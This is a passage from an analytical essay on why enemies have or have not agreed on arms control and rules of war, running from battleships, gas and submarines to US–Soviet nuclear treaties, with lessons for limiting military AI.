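Smaller leaks also make a deal harder to sustain. Suppose inspections raise the value of conflict to 6.7 for A and lower it to 2.9 for B. The security requirement still holds, and B would still forfeit at most 0.4 if A caught it cheating. But A now insists on at least 6.7, so a deal leaves B at most 3.3, down from 3.4. Successful arming would still bring B 6, so the temptation to cheat grows from 0.17 to about 0.18 and the necessary detection rate rises from 41% to 44%. The margins are narrow partly because the example assumes a deal saves only 0.4 out of 10. States that stood to save more could tolerate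 more leakage.

In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm and both inspect. If the trade-off is too severe for either state, they cannot reach a deal. They also argue that without a deal, both states know that the state refusing inspections is arming, so it gains nothing by hiding this. It keeps inspectors out only because they would weaken it in a conflict. Refusing inspectors is therefore poor evidence that a state is cheating.

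Coe and Vaynman show that a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying. This result relies on their assumption that a state can't make much progress in arming in a single period. If λ doubles to 0.2 in the example, even certain detection fails, because B has a one-in-five chance of finishing the weapon before A can react. A missile factory takes years to build, but a software team might need only weeks. The same difficulty appears in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), a model of a US–Chinese pause in AI development. As computing power grows during the pause, a cheat can catch up sooner and the victim has less time to respond.

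The trade-off is more severe when inspectors would see more than the banned activity. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making fissile material, the explosive ingredient of nuclear weapons, with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Plants that make fissile material are large, slow and few in number, so inspectors can watch them without entering many military sites. Bomb-making is small and quick, and it can pass for ordinary explosives testing at any of many bases, so a ban on it would require much more intrusive inspections. Secretive governments also have more to lose from any inspection than open ones, because much less about them is already public.

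Inspectors probably couldn't check software that an army runs on the same networks as its war plans without also learning military secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this trade-off between verification and security to AI. It concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but that an agreement to control the development of superintelligence has a better chance.

### Saddam's palaces

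Coe and Vaynman's most detailed case is Iraq between the Gulf War and the American invasion of 2003. UN inspectors searched for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq obstructed some of their visits, and senior officials in Washington concluded that it was hiding weapons. But Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 and had no such weapons when the invasion began.

Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspections to protect himself. The United States was trying to organise his overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspectors needed access to the presidential palaces, which were big enough to conceal weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. They needed to question the Special Security Office, which was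 responsible for hiding the weapons programmes but also for his personal security. Nearly every visit that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. On captured tapes, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

The United States couldn't tell from outside whether Iraq still had weapons programmes. Its intelligence agencies had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before the Gulf War, and for years afterwards they missed most of the biological one. The biological programme came to light only because Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. By 2002, American analysts were so used to Iraqi concealment that a lack of evidence did not reassure them.

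The inspectors worked for the United Nations, which was supposed to be neutral. Coe and Vaynman suggest using neutral third parties to escape the trade-off, because they could report on compliance and keep everything else secret. This can go wrong, as it did in Iraq, when one side's spies join the inspection team.

The case supports the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman go too far in treating the danger to the regime as Iraq's only reason for turning inspectors away. Iraq had hidden real programmes for several years after the war and planned to revive them once sanctions ended. A government with such plans has a motive to keep inspectors away from its scientists even if nobody is trying to overthrow it. Iraq was also a weak state facing a superpower, and the leaders of the United States, China and Russia have less reason to fear that an inspection will end in a coup.

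Coe and Vaynman's other cases are the attempts to limit arms between the world wars, when states capped battleships, which spies could count, but not aircraft or armies, and the US–Soviet rivalry. By their calculation, the arms races in all three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The rivals would have spent much of that money even if inspections had been harmless, so the figure overstates the cost of the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman claim only that the trade-off explains a substantial portion of all failures to control arms. That seems right, but three cases can't show how large the portion is.

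### When politics becomes unpredictable

The trade-off changes slowly, yet governments sometimes suddenly reach agreements they had refused for years. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that domestic political change can trigger these agreements. A new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or a wave of protest makes a state harder for its rival to predict. Vaynman argues that this uncertainty, which most scholars regard as dangerous, makes arms control more likely, because a government that was sure its rival would cheat now has some reason to doubt that it will.

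Suppose, as an invented example, that without monitoring, an agreement with an honest rival is worth 10 to a state. It is worth 9 with light monitoring, such as exchanges of data, and 6 with intrusive inspections, which cost money and expose secrets. If the rival cheats, the state loses 12 without monitoring, 8 with light monitoring and 3 with inspections. The table shows the average result at different levels of suspicion.

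| Chance that the rival cheats | No monitoring | Light monitoring | Intrusive inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.8 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| 30% | 3.4 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| 60% | −3.2 | −1.2 | 0.6 |
| 90% | −9.8 | −6.3 | −2.1 |

At 10%, the two states do best with an informal understanding and no monitoring. If upheaval in the rival's capital raises the figure to 30%, a formal agreement with light monitoring becomes the better choice. Vaynman calls this path "hedging". At 90%, no agreement is worth signing. If upheaval lowers the figure to 60%, a deal becomes worthwhile, but only with intrusive inspections. Vaynman calls this path "risking".

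Agreement doesn't require the rival to have changed for the better. A state that puts the chance of cheating at 60% still thinks its rival is more likely to cheat than not. Vaynman's opening example is the INF Treaty, which US and Soviet leaders concluded in 1987 while each side still doubted the other. Other cases in the book include the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel and the 1999 Lahore Declaration between India and Pakistan. In an endorsement of the book, Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, wrote that American, Russian and Chinese policymakers should look for openings "during times of rapid change and mistrust".

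Great powers that expect each other to cheat would have to take risks to reach an agreement on military AI, and they would still need inspections. A new leader may make a government willing to give up more for an agreement, but that would not reduce what a foreign inspector would learn from an army's targeting software.

### Different reasons to sign

An agreement also has to serve some purpose for each government that signs it, and those purposes may conflict. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* connects three aims of arms control to beliefs about why wars happen. People who blame arms manufacturers and military institutions seek disarmament to shrink both. Those who blame weapons that reward whoever strikes first seek stability by limiting those weapons but not defensive ones. Those who blame aggressive states seek advantage by keeping such states weaker than peaceful ones.

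Disarmers would welcome even a narrow ban on autonomous weapons as a first step. Believers in stability would ask whether the ban covered the systems most likely to start a war by accident, perhaps drones that hunt for missile launchers, and might see no point in banning guns that shoot down incoming rockets. Those seeking advantage would ask which country was ahead in autonomous weapons.

Maurer explains that all three aims have serious critics. Disarmament may remove the weapons that were deterring an attack. Many weapons can't be neatly classified as offensive or defensive. And governments rarely agree on which state is the aggressor, especially when they are negotiating with that state.

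A government can sign an agreement for conflicting reasons. In 1972 the Nixon administration accepted strict limits on missile defences partly because some officials considered such defences dangerous, while others wanted to hold the Soviet Union back until Congress would pay for better American ones. The first group thought the limits should be permanent, while the second expected to discard them. Such a dispute can stay hidden for decades after the agreement is signed.

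Coe and Vaynman doubt that the pursuit of advantage explains why agreements are rare. They argue that a state that wants to be stronger than its rival should still want to achieve this at the lowest possible cost. If both sides know that an arms race would leave one of them with a three-to-two lead, they could agree to that ratio and save the money.

That reply depends on both sides knowing how the race would end. In the model they do, because each state knows the value of conflict to the other. Suppose instead that B wrongly believes conflict would be worth 4 to it, while A still expects 6.6. Together they expect 10.6 from a prize worth only 10, so no agreement can satisfy both, even if inspections are perfect and reveal no secrets. With battleships, each side could at least count the other's shipyards. Nobody has a comparable way to predict who will lead in military AI ten years from now,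 so both Washington and Beijing can plausibly expect to win.

### "Best when least needed"

The strategist Colin Gray thought arms control was misconceived. He wrote that it "works best when least needed", as quoted in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 13-9* (2022). His book *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992) calls this the Arms Control Paradox. According to the summary on LibraryCat, a library catalogue, the more motivated states are to fight one another, the less interest they have in significant limits on their weapons. Friendly states can agree easily but have little need to.

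His argument still has influential supporters. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, reviews a century of American experience and concludes that rivals ignore limits when they become inconvenient, while using treaties to hold back the American programmes they fear most. Dodge also rejects the idea that rivals arm mainly in response to the United States. After the Cold War, Washington cut its nuclear forces and stopped testing warheads, yet China still began a major nuclear buildup. In a foreword, the strategist Keith Payne writes that arms control follows better political relations rather than producing them. Dodge proposes that Washington appoint a "Red Team" to challenge its negotiators' assumptions, but does not tell it to give up on arms control.

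*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) starts from the premise that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks, but it also accepts that limits on military AI may bring little security without credible verification.

Gray's pattern is real, but it has more than one possible explanation. Agreements may tend to appear as hostility fades because hostility was the obstacle. Or rivals may become more willing to admit inspectors once they no longer expect an attack, in which case a better method of inspection might allow an agreement earlier. Vaynman's account of 1987 also weakens the claim that friendship must come first. Three months before the INF Treaty was signed, Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to cooperate. Gray could reply that the worst of the hostility had already passed, since Soviet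 cooperation was at least open to debate. That reply has some force, because in the table above, a state that is 90% sure its rival will cheat should sign nothing.

Dodge's complaint about cheating fits the game theory better than it fits the conclusion that arms control must fail. In a prisoner's dilemma, states can be expected to break promises when nobody checks, or when somebody checks and then does nothing. Payne accuses Washington of the latter, saying it is reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If so, better sensors would not have helped much, because detection deters a state only if the victim is willing to respond.

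In writing "least needed," Gray also assumes that hostile states need arms control mainly to set the large limits they refuse to accept. They may need smaller agreements just as much. Hostile states have at least as much reason as any others to prevent a stray drone from starting a war, and they can agree on a procedure for that without giving up any weapons.

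## When have enemies agreed on rules of war?

Enemies have agreed on rules of war many times, and a few of those rules have survived a world war. The rules that lasted mostly covered weapons that armies could do without or that the other side could use in retaliation. Rules that denied a navy or an air force something it badly wanted usually collapsed within months of the first battle.

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts to agree on rules of war from ancient India to the present and explained the results by whether a rule was desirable and feasible. A rule is desirable if states think the harm a weapon does, in suffering, civilian deaths or instability, outweighs its military value. To be feasible, it needs a clear line between what is allowed and what is not, forces that can comply in practice, some way for states to see whether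 others are complying, and a small enough group of states whose consent matters. Scharre and Lamberth count a rule as successful only if it changed what states did, whether or not they signed a treaty.

### Bullets, balloons and gas

In 1863 the Russian army developed a bullet that exploded on hitting a hard surface, to blow up ammunition stores. Four years later it had a version that would explode on hitting a person. Russia then invited the other European powers to St Petersburg, where in 1868 they renounced explosive and incendiary projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. They gave up very little military advantage, because an ordinary bullet already puts most soldiers it hits out of action, and Russia could expect its rivals to copy the invention.

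Armies have since violated the wording of the declaration by using tracer rounds, small grenades and explosive bullets for use against equipment, all of them under 400 grams. But they have rarely used bullets meant to explode inside the body, so the declaration's purpose has outlasted its weight limit. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a ban on a new weapon is more likely to last if it describes what the weapon is for, because technical details change. The CCW's experts instead described autonomous weapons by capability.

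At The Hague in 1899, governments also banned expanding bullets, projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas, and dropping explosives from balloons, but only the ban on expanding bullets survived the First World War.

Expanding bullets flatten on impact and make a wider wound. Britain, which used them in its colonial wars, opposed the declaration banning them and accepted it only in 1907. Police forces still prefer them because they stop a person more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. Armies have nevertheless kept to the ban with few exceptions. The United States never joined the declaration and has used expanding bullets in some hostage rescues and counterterrorism operations, but its soldiers do not generally carry them.

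The balloon ban was a five-year pause on a technology whose usefulness nobody could yet judge. Governments renewed it in 1907, but Germany, France and Russia did not join. That year governments also forbade the bombardment of undefended towns by any means. In August 1914 a German airship bombed Liège and killed nine civilians.

The gas ban required no sacrifice in 1899, because no army had a gas weapon worth using. By the spring of 1915 the armies in France were stuck in their trenches and desperate to break the deadlock. Germany also feared that France would get an effective gas weapon first. French troops had tried tear gas grenades in August 1914, and American newspapers had reported, wrongly, that France had a poison gas shell. In January 1915 Germany fired 18,000 tear gas shells at Russian troops, but the chemical liquefied in the cold. On 22 April, near Ypres, German soldiers opened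 5,730 canisters by hand and let the breeze carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines.

Germany argued that the declaration covered only projectiles, and that the gas at Ypres had come from canisters. This was correct, but it did not excuse the gas shells Germany had fired in January. Britain responded with chlorine within months, and by the end of the war the two sides had fired 66 million gas shells. Gas killed an estimated 90,000 people, less than 1% of the war's dead, and had little effect on the outcome.

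### Why armies held back gas in the Second World War

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas but let states keep their stocks. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the ban would lapse if an enemy broke it, which turned it into a promise not to use gas first.

Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had accepted the Geneva Protocol. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China had gas to retaliate with. In World War II, Germany used poison gas to murder civilians in the Holocaust. However, Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas and did not use it on the battlefield.

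The usual explanation is reciprocity, which means keeping a rule because the enemy can answer a breach in kind. Scharre and Lamberth add that by 1939 governments knew from experience that gas would make the war more horrible without winning it. Together these reasons explain Europe well, but they don't explain some other cases. Price and Tannenwald (1996), in *The Culture of National Security*, note that the United States did not use gas against Japan, although it faced no threat of retaliation in kind. Japan had some gas but no prospect of matching American attacks. They also cite the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Algeria. By then many governments probably regarded gas as something a respectable army did not use, whether or not the enemy could retaliate.

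The rule against gas was also unusually simple. Schelling observed that enemies in the middle of a war can't negotiate exceptions, so each has to guess which limit the other will respect. "No gas" avoided the questions that "some gas" would have raised about how much, where and against whom.

Bombing had no clear line between permitted and forbidden attacks. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany all accepted President Franklin Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians. Germany then bombed Warsaw, arguing that a city with air defences was not "undefended". Poland could do little in return. Hitler at first ordered his air force not to start an air war against Britain, which could retaliate much more heavily. After German bombers hit Rotterdam in May 1940, Britain began attacking oil, rail and industrial targets in German towns, but its bombing was too inaccurate to spare nearby houses.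 On 24 August several German crews lost their way at night and bombed central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Germany began the Blitz two weeks later.

Both governments wanted to avoid attacks on their cities. But a lost bomber crew could break the bombing rule by accident, whereas gas stayed in depots until headquarters released it. An autonomous drone that attacks the wrong target is more like the lost crew.

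### Battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of navies rather than their conduct. It capped Japan's tonnage in large warships at 60% of what Britain and the United States were each allowed, and France's and Italy's at 35% each. The British and American governments wanted to avoid a ruinous building race. Japan accepted the smaller share partly because both governments promised not to strengthen fortifications at most of their western Pacific bases. The members gave up real power by scrapping or cancelling dozens of battleships and battle cruisers, which most admirals still considered the decisive weapon at sea. The limits held for 14 years.

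Coe and Vaynman attribute this to how easily spies could check on battleships, which took years to build, usually in the open. In 1921 a British official wrote that the Admiralty would soon hear of any new one. Aircraft and armies were much harder to limit, because an airliner could become a bomber and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Allied inspectors had managed to supervise such limits in defeated Germany, so governments knew inspections could work.

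But Britain would not accept inspectors at home. Some of its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty did not want to reveal the "bareness of the cupboard". British officials also worried about what France would think, since it was counting on Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany. American officials feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

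This account explains the limits on battleships better than the failure of general disarmament. Germany left the disarmament conference in October 1933 because its government meant to rearm, and no inspection scheme would have reconciled that aim with what France wanted. The Admiralty also overrated its spies. In 1932 it saw no need for inspections to establish the size of a ship's guns, but after the limits expired, Japan built the battleship *Yamato* behind screens, and the United States learned the true size of its guns only after the war.

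Many Japanese naval officers had resented their ratio from the start. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, walked out of the talks on a successor in January 1936, and let the limits lapse at the end of that year. A state will support a fixed ratio only while it accepts its assigned rank, and China would probably object to any cap on military AI that preserved an American lead.

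### Submarines

Britain lived on imported food and had more to fear from submarines than any other power, so in 1922 it proposed banning them. France and others refused because submarines gave weaker navies a cheap way to threaten a stronger one. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 and a protocol of 1936 instead restricted how submarines could be used. Submarines had to follow the same law as surface warships, which meant stopping a merchant ship and getting its crew to safety before sinking it. Britain gave up almost nothing by obeying this rule. But a submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost surprise, could easily be rammed, and had no room for the other ship's crew.

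The problem had already arisen in the First World War. At first, German submarine captains warned merchant ships before attacking. The British government armed its merchant ships and assured Parliament that they would not fight warships, but told their captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. The United States proposed that both sides restrict their submarines to stopping and searching merchant ships. Germany agreed, but Britain refused, saying that submarines could not follow such a rule in practice. In 1917 Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare.

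In September 1939 Hitler again ordered his submarines to obey the law. Britain armed its merchant ships again, and even an unarmed ship could now radio a submarine's position to the Royal Navy. Within weeks Germany allowed attacks without warning on ships that used their radios when stopped. The United States, which had protested against such attacks in the previous war, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

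The submarine rule failed, even though everyone could see the breaches and both sides had submarines, because a crew that followed it put itself in great danger. A requirement that a person approve every drone strike could fail for a similar reason. When the enemy jams the radio link, the drone is useless unless it strikes without approval.

### Germs, lasers and mines

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans possession as well as use. Britain proposed it. The United States gave up very little by signing because it had already renounced germ weapons on its own in 1969. The convention does not provide for inspections. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed and then ran a vast secret germ weapons programme into the 1990s. When anthrax leaked from a laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed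 more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

Scharre and Lamberth rate the Biological Weapons Convention as generally successful, with some exceptions. Most of its members have stayed away from germ weapons. But the rating is generous as a measure of restraint between great powers, because the Soviet Union, one of the two superpowers, cheated from the start and on an enormous scale.

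Blinding lasers are a more encouraging precedent. In 1995 the CCW's members banned lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, before any army had deployed them widely. The United States, China and Russia all joined, and no army appears to have adopted such weapons since. The three countries gave up little by joining, because armies may still use lasers to dazzle soldiers temporarily or guide bombs, and may still lawfully kill enemy soldiers. A ban on some kind of autonomous weapon might have to be about as narrow for all three to accept it.

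The CCW's 1980 rules on landmines were much less effective. They required armies to keep mines away from civilians, partly by marking and fencing minefields, and many armies ignored them. By the mid-1990s, more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries. When the CCW took up the subject in 1995, only 14 governments supported a complete ban, far too few under its consensus rule. Campaign groups and sympathetic governments, led by Canada, moved the negotiations outside the CCW, and 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997. A similar campaign led in 2008 to a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs that often fail to explode at first but can go off later when civilians pick them up.

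Many signatories of the mine ban treaty had no neighbour likely to invade them, so they seemed to lose little by giving up mines. They still destroyed or retired more than 53 million. The cluster munitions treaty sounds absolute because its drafters put the compromises into the definitions. Australia, for example, made sure it could keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank submunitions.

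The United States, Russia and China also stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty, and Russia has used both mines and cluster munitions in Ukraine. Lithuania left that treaty in March 2025. Five countries withdrew from the mine ban in 2025, but Scharre and Lamberth note that Finland and Ukraine were talking about leaving it as early as 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea. The mine ban began to lose members only when some of them came to expect that they would need mines.

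### Five conditions, and the cases that do not fit

These cases suggest five conditions under which enemies have a shared interest in a rule and can keep it. None holds in every case.

| Condition | Cases that fit | Cases that do not fit | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon has low military value | Exploding bullets, blinding lasers, gas after 1918 | Battleships, expanding bullets | Best guide to which bans last, but no help with numerical limits |
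| The victim can retaliate | Gas withheld in Europe but used on Ethiopia and China | Gas in 1915, submarines, American restraint towards Japan | Works only if both sides would rather nobody used the weapon |
| The line is clear | "No gas", blinding lasers | Germ weapons, where the line was clear and the Soviet Union crossed it in secret | Helps to prevent accidents and excuses, but not deliberate cheating |
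| Others can see a breach | Battleships | Submarine attacks, which everyone saw and nobody stopped | Useful only if the victim can respond |
| A substitute is available | Lasers that only dazzle, ordinary bullets | The Soviet germ programme, run by a state with thousands of nuclear weapons | Makes a rule cheaper, but a state may want both weapons |

Military value is the most useful of the five conditions and also the easiest to misuse. If historians conclude that a weapon was unimportant because states gave it up, no case can ever count against the condition. The test has to be what governments believed beforehand, and they have often judged badly. In 1899 many delegates thought submarines would be good only for coastal defence. In 1915 generals hoped that gas would break the stalemate. Governments now expect a great deal from military AI, and those expectations will discourage them from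 accepting limits even if they turn out to be wrong.

The threat of retaliation in kind doesn't deter either side if both think the weapon will help them win. In 1915, the prospect that France would also use gas gave Germany a reason to use it sooner.

The conditions are unfavourable to the rule that campaigners most want for military AI, which is human control over each attack by an autonomous weapon. Armies value these weapons highly, where to draw the line is disputed, and breaches are hard to see. The conditions are more favourable to the Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons. A leader who wants to stay in charge has little use for a machine that could launch a nuclear war by itself, and the victim of a launch could retaliate. A rival couldn't check that a human was still making the decision, but that matters less if neither government wants to hand the decision to a machine.

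States wrote rules for submarines and poison gas without limiting engines or chemistry. Scharre and Lamberth use this history to answer some sceptics, who think arms control is impossible for AI simply because it is a general technology. They agree that banning all AI would be as hopeless as banning industrialization would have been in the 1890s, but they point out that where the earlier rules failed, the civilian uses of the technology were not to blame. The argument is convincing only up to a point, because a submarine was a separate machine that anyone could recognise, whereas a permitted drone and a forbidden one may differ by only a few files.

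### Reciprocity or military culture?

The political scientist James Morrow found that a rule's legal status has some bearing on whether it holds, whereas Scharre and Lamberth think it has little or none. In *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, Morrow (2009) rated how well each side in a war obeyed the rules, on a four-step scale from full compliance to none. The data cover all wars between states from 1899 to 1991, according to *Gaming the Laws of War*, The New Rambler's review of Morrow's later book. When both enemies had ratified the relevant treaty, each responded to the other's violations 28 to 162% more strongly than when only one or neither had. Full compliance was also slightly more common. Joint ratification therefore seems to have strengthened responses to violations more than it prevented them.

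The subject of a rule affected compliance about as much as reciprocity did. States complied best with the bans on chemical and biological weapons and worst with the rules protecting civilians. Morrow attributes this ranking to who can commit a violation. Any soldier can kill a prisoner, but nobody can use gas until commanders hand it out. When individuals can break a rule on their own, an enemy can't easily tell indiscipline from policy, so two governments that both meant to comply can end up repeatedly retaliating against each other.

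Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, reports that democracies that ratify a treaty are more likely to obey it, while ratification makes no difference to how other governments behave. On that evidence, American ratification of a treaty on military AI would give Beijing some reason to expect compliance, but Chinese or Russian ratification would give Washington very little. However, averages over a century of wars are a weak basis for predicting what any one government will do, and American officials would probably be sceptical of Chinese or Russian commitments anyway.

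Watts (2009), in *Reciprocity and the Law of War*, traces the modern law to rules that bound a state only towards enemies with the same commitments, and that it could suspend if the enemy broke them. The Geneva Conventions reject such conditions and require respect "in all circumstances", although the Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026) argues that states and soldiers still expect restraint in return. The change was a good one because retaliation often harms people who had no say in the original breach, and it can continue after it has lost any purpose it had. Morrow describes how, in August 1945, Japanese officers heard the emperor announce the surrender and then beheaded 17 captured American airmen under a law meant to deter air raids.

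*Which norms matter?* (Legro, 1997) compared the rules on submarines, bombing and gas in the Second World War and found that the culture of each armed service, meaning its settled beliefs about how to fight, explained restraint better than the strength of the international rule. The submarine rule was among the clearest and most widely accepted of its time, yet it was the first to fail. Germany's submarine force had prepared to attack merchant shipping, while the Royal Navy thought mainly about battleships. Britain's air force had built itself around long-range bombing, and Germany's around supporting the army. Most armies thought gas got in the way of the war they wanted to fight.

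Legro's argument explains some things that reciprocity can't. Germany and Britain both had bombers and both feared retaliation, but Britain was the first to widen the air war between them to targets on land. The American order of December 1941 is harder to explain with his argument, since the US Navy had also trained its submarines mainly to fight warships. Three rules in one war are also a small sample. Morrow has far more cases, but the pattern in them is weak. The two sides' records differed more often than they matched, and the gas war between Britain and Germany after 1915 was much worse than the statistics would predict.

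The two explanations are compatible. Culture may determine which side breaks a rule first, and reciprocity may determine how quickly the other side follows. If Legro is right, the way an army trains is a better sign of its intentions than its government's position at talks in Geneva. An army that has built its war plans around autonomous drones will press for permission to use them, even if its diplomats have signed an agreement restricting them.

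### Proposals that never became treaties

Most lists of arms control agreements leave out failed attempts, which makes success look more common than it was. Scharre and Lamberth count 17 years between 1874 and 1938 in which the leading military powers met to discuss arms control, and many of those meetings produced nothing. The rules on air warfare that experts drafted in 1923 never came into force, and the conference that opened in 1932 failed to limit armies. Scharre and Lamberth include several such failures, but they can't list the ideas that foreign ministries dropped before anyone proposed them.

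Most lists also omit unwritten restraint. During the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-toothed bayonet after reports that enemy troops were torturing and killing soldiers they caught with it. The United States and the Soviet Union both cancelled anti-satellite weapons programmes in the 1980s, although no treaty required them to. Two rivals could show similar restraint over some use of military AI, and outsiders might not notice.

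The missing proposals also make the five conditions look more reliable than they are. In 1899 Russia proposed a ban on submarines. Few delegates thought the weapon very valuable, a total ban would have drawn a clear line, and no country yet had a submarine fleet to scrap, but the conference rejected the proposal. Many delegates believed submarines would mainly help small countries defend their coasts, and a weapon with little value to a great power could still be worth a lot to a state that couldn't afford battleships.

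## Does the US–Soviet nuclear precedent fit military AI?

The nuclear precedent fits military AI only in part. It shows that governments can limit their most important weapons even when each expects the other to cheat. But the United States and the Soviet Union mainly limited large objects that satellites could count or inspectors could recognise. It also took them 26 years to get from the first proposal for controlling nuclear weapons to the first agreement limiting how many each side had.

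### Two early failures

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own all the world's fissile material. According to the Department of Energy, their report rejected inspections and policing as the main method of control. President Truman's negotiator, Bernard Baruch, added penalties for violators that no member of the UN Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working, while the Soviet Union would have to stop trying to build its own.

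Soviet diplomats replied to the Baruch Plan with a plan to ban the bomb first. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which Stalin also approved a call for international inspection. A few weeks earlier, a scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. At the end of December, a UN commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But Moscow could veto the plan in the Security Council, and the Department of Energy's *International Control* calls it "a dead letter by early 1947".

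*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Soviet diplomats said so at the time. But in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Andrei Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet counter-proposal, was certain forty years later that Stalin would never have given up the bomb, so a fairer plan would probably have failed too.

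In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each country would let the other photograph its territory from the air. Moscow called this spying. A 1951 CIA report had concluded that inspections would generally teach the United States more than the Soviet Union, although Moscow would gain heavily from inspecting American atomic research. American officials also proposed some inspections they would not have considered safe at home, confident that Moscow would refuse and take the blame. In 1959 the Soviet Union did accept inspections in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets to protect.

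### A test ban without inspectors

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war and made their talks on banning nuclear tests more urgent. Each could detect explosions in the air, in space or under water from outside the other's territory. But instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. By early 1963 the disagreement had come down to the number of inspections, with the Soviet Union offering three a year and the United States wanting seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recalls this dispute as a warning for AI.

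The Cuban missile crisis made both leaders want an agreement, but it did not make inspections any more acceptable, and the two sides never settled their disagreement over them. Soviet officials regarded compulsory inspections as espionage, and American analysts thought Moscow mainly feared that inspectors would find targets for a first strike. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain instead agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did much less to slow the development of new weapons, and both superpowers carried out more tests after it than before.

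The superpowers also agreed on limits to other countries' weapons. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes how, between 1964 and 1966, they settled a dispute over nuclear sharing in NATO. Washington had been planning a nuclear-armed NATO fleet, which Moscow feared would bring West Germany closer to a bomb. The two governments agreed to keep existing arrangements in Europe and deny West Germany an independent nuclear force, which opened the way to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

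### What changed between 1964 and 1972

In January 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels. The plan called for extensive inspections, which the Soviet Union rejected. American officials privately doubted that they could accept them either, because an inspector who examined American warheads might learn how they were meant to get past enemy defences. But Washington didn't think it could verify a freeze without inspections.

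In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I, which capped long-range missile launchers for five years. Coe and Vaynman attribute the different outcomes in 1964 and 1972 to better satellites. American satellites could reliably detect launchers but not the missiles inside them, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines, and Washington dropped its demand for inspections. Each side would rely on its own national technical means, such as satellites, and both promised not to interfere with the other's or deliberately hide launchers from them.

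Soviet spokesmen were still calling spy satellites unlawful in 1960, according to a declassified history released by the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites. The Soviet Union then launched its own. By 1972, without needing each other's permission, both countries had much of what Open Skies had offered.

The nuclear balance also changed between 1964 and 1972, which weakens this comparison. In 1964 the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, and a freeze would have preserved that lead. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more launchers, but the United States had more bombers and warheads, so neither was clearly ahead. Better satellite monitoring and parity arrived at about the same time, so these two cases can't show which mattered more.

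### Cost and advantage in the ABM Treaty

Nixon and Brezhnev also signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles. *The Purposes of Arms Control* traces the idea to President Lyndon Johnson, who was already paying for the Vietnam War and large social programmes and wanted to avoid a race in missile defences as well. But Nixon wanted to build them, and his administration proposed a dozen-site system called Safeguard. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over money for the first phase, and the vice president broke the tie.

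The vote changed the Pentagon's position. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought American technology would eventually produce much better defences than the Soviet Union could build. But if Congress was not going to pay for twelve sites and might allow only one or two, they wanted to hold the Soviet Union to the same number. So they joined the State Department and other opponents of missile defences in supporting a strict limit.

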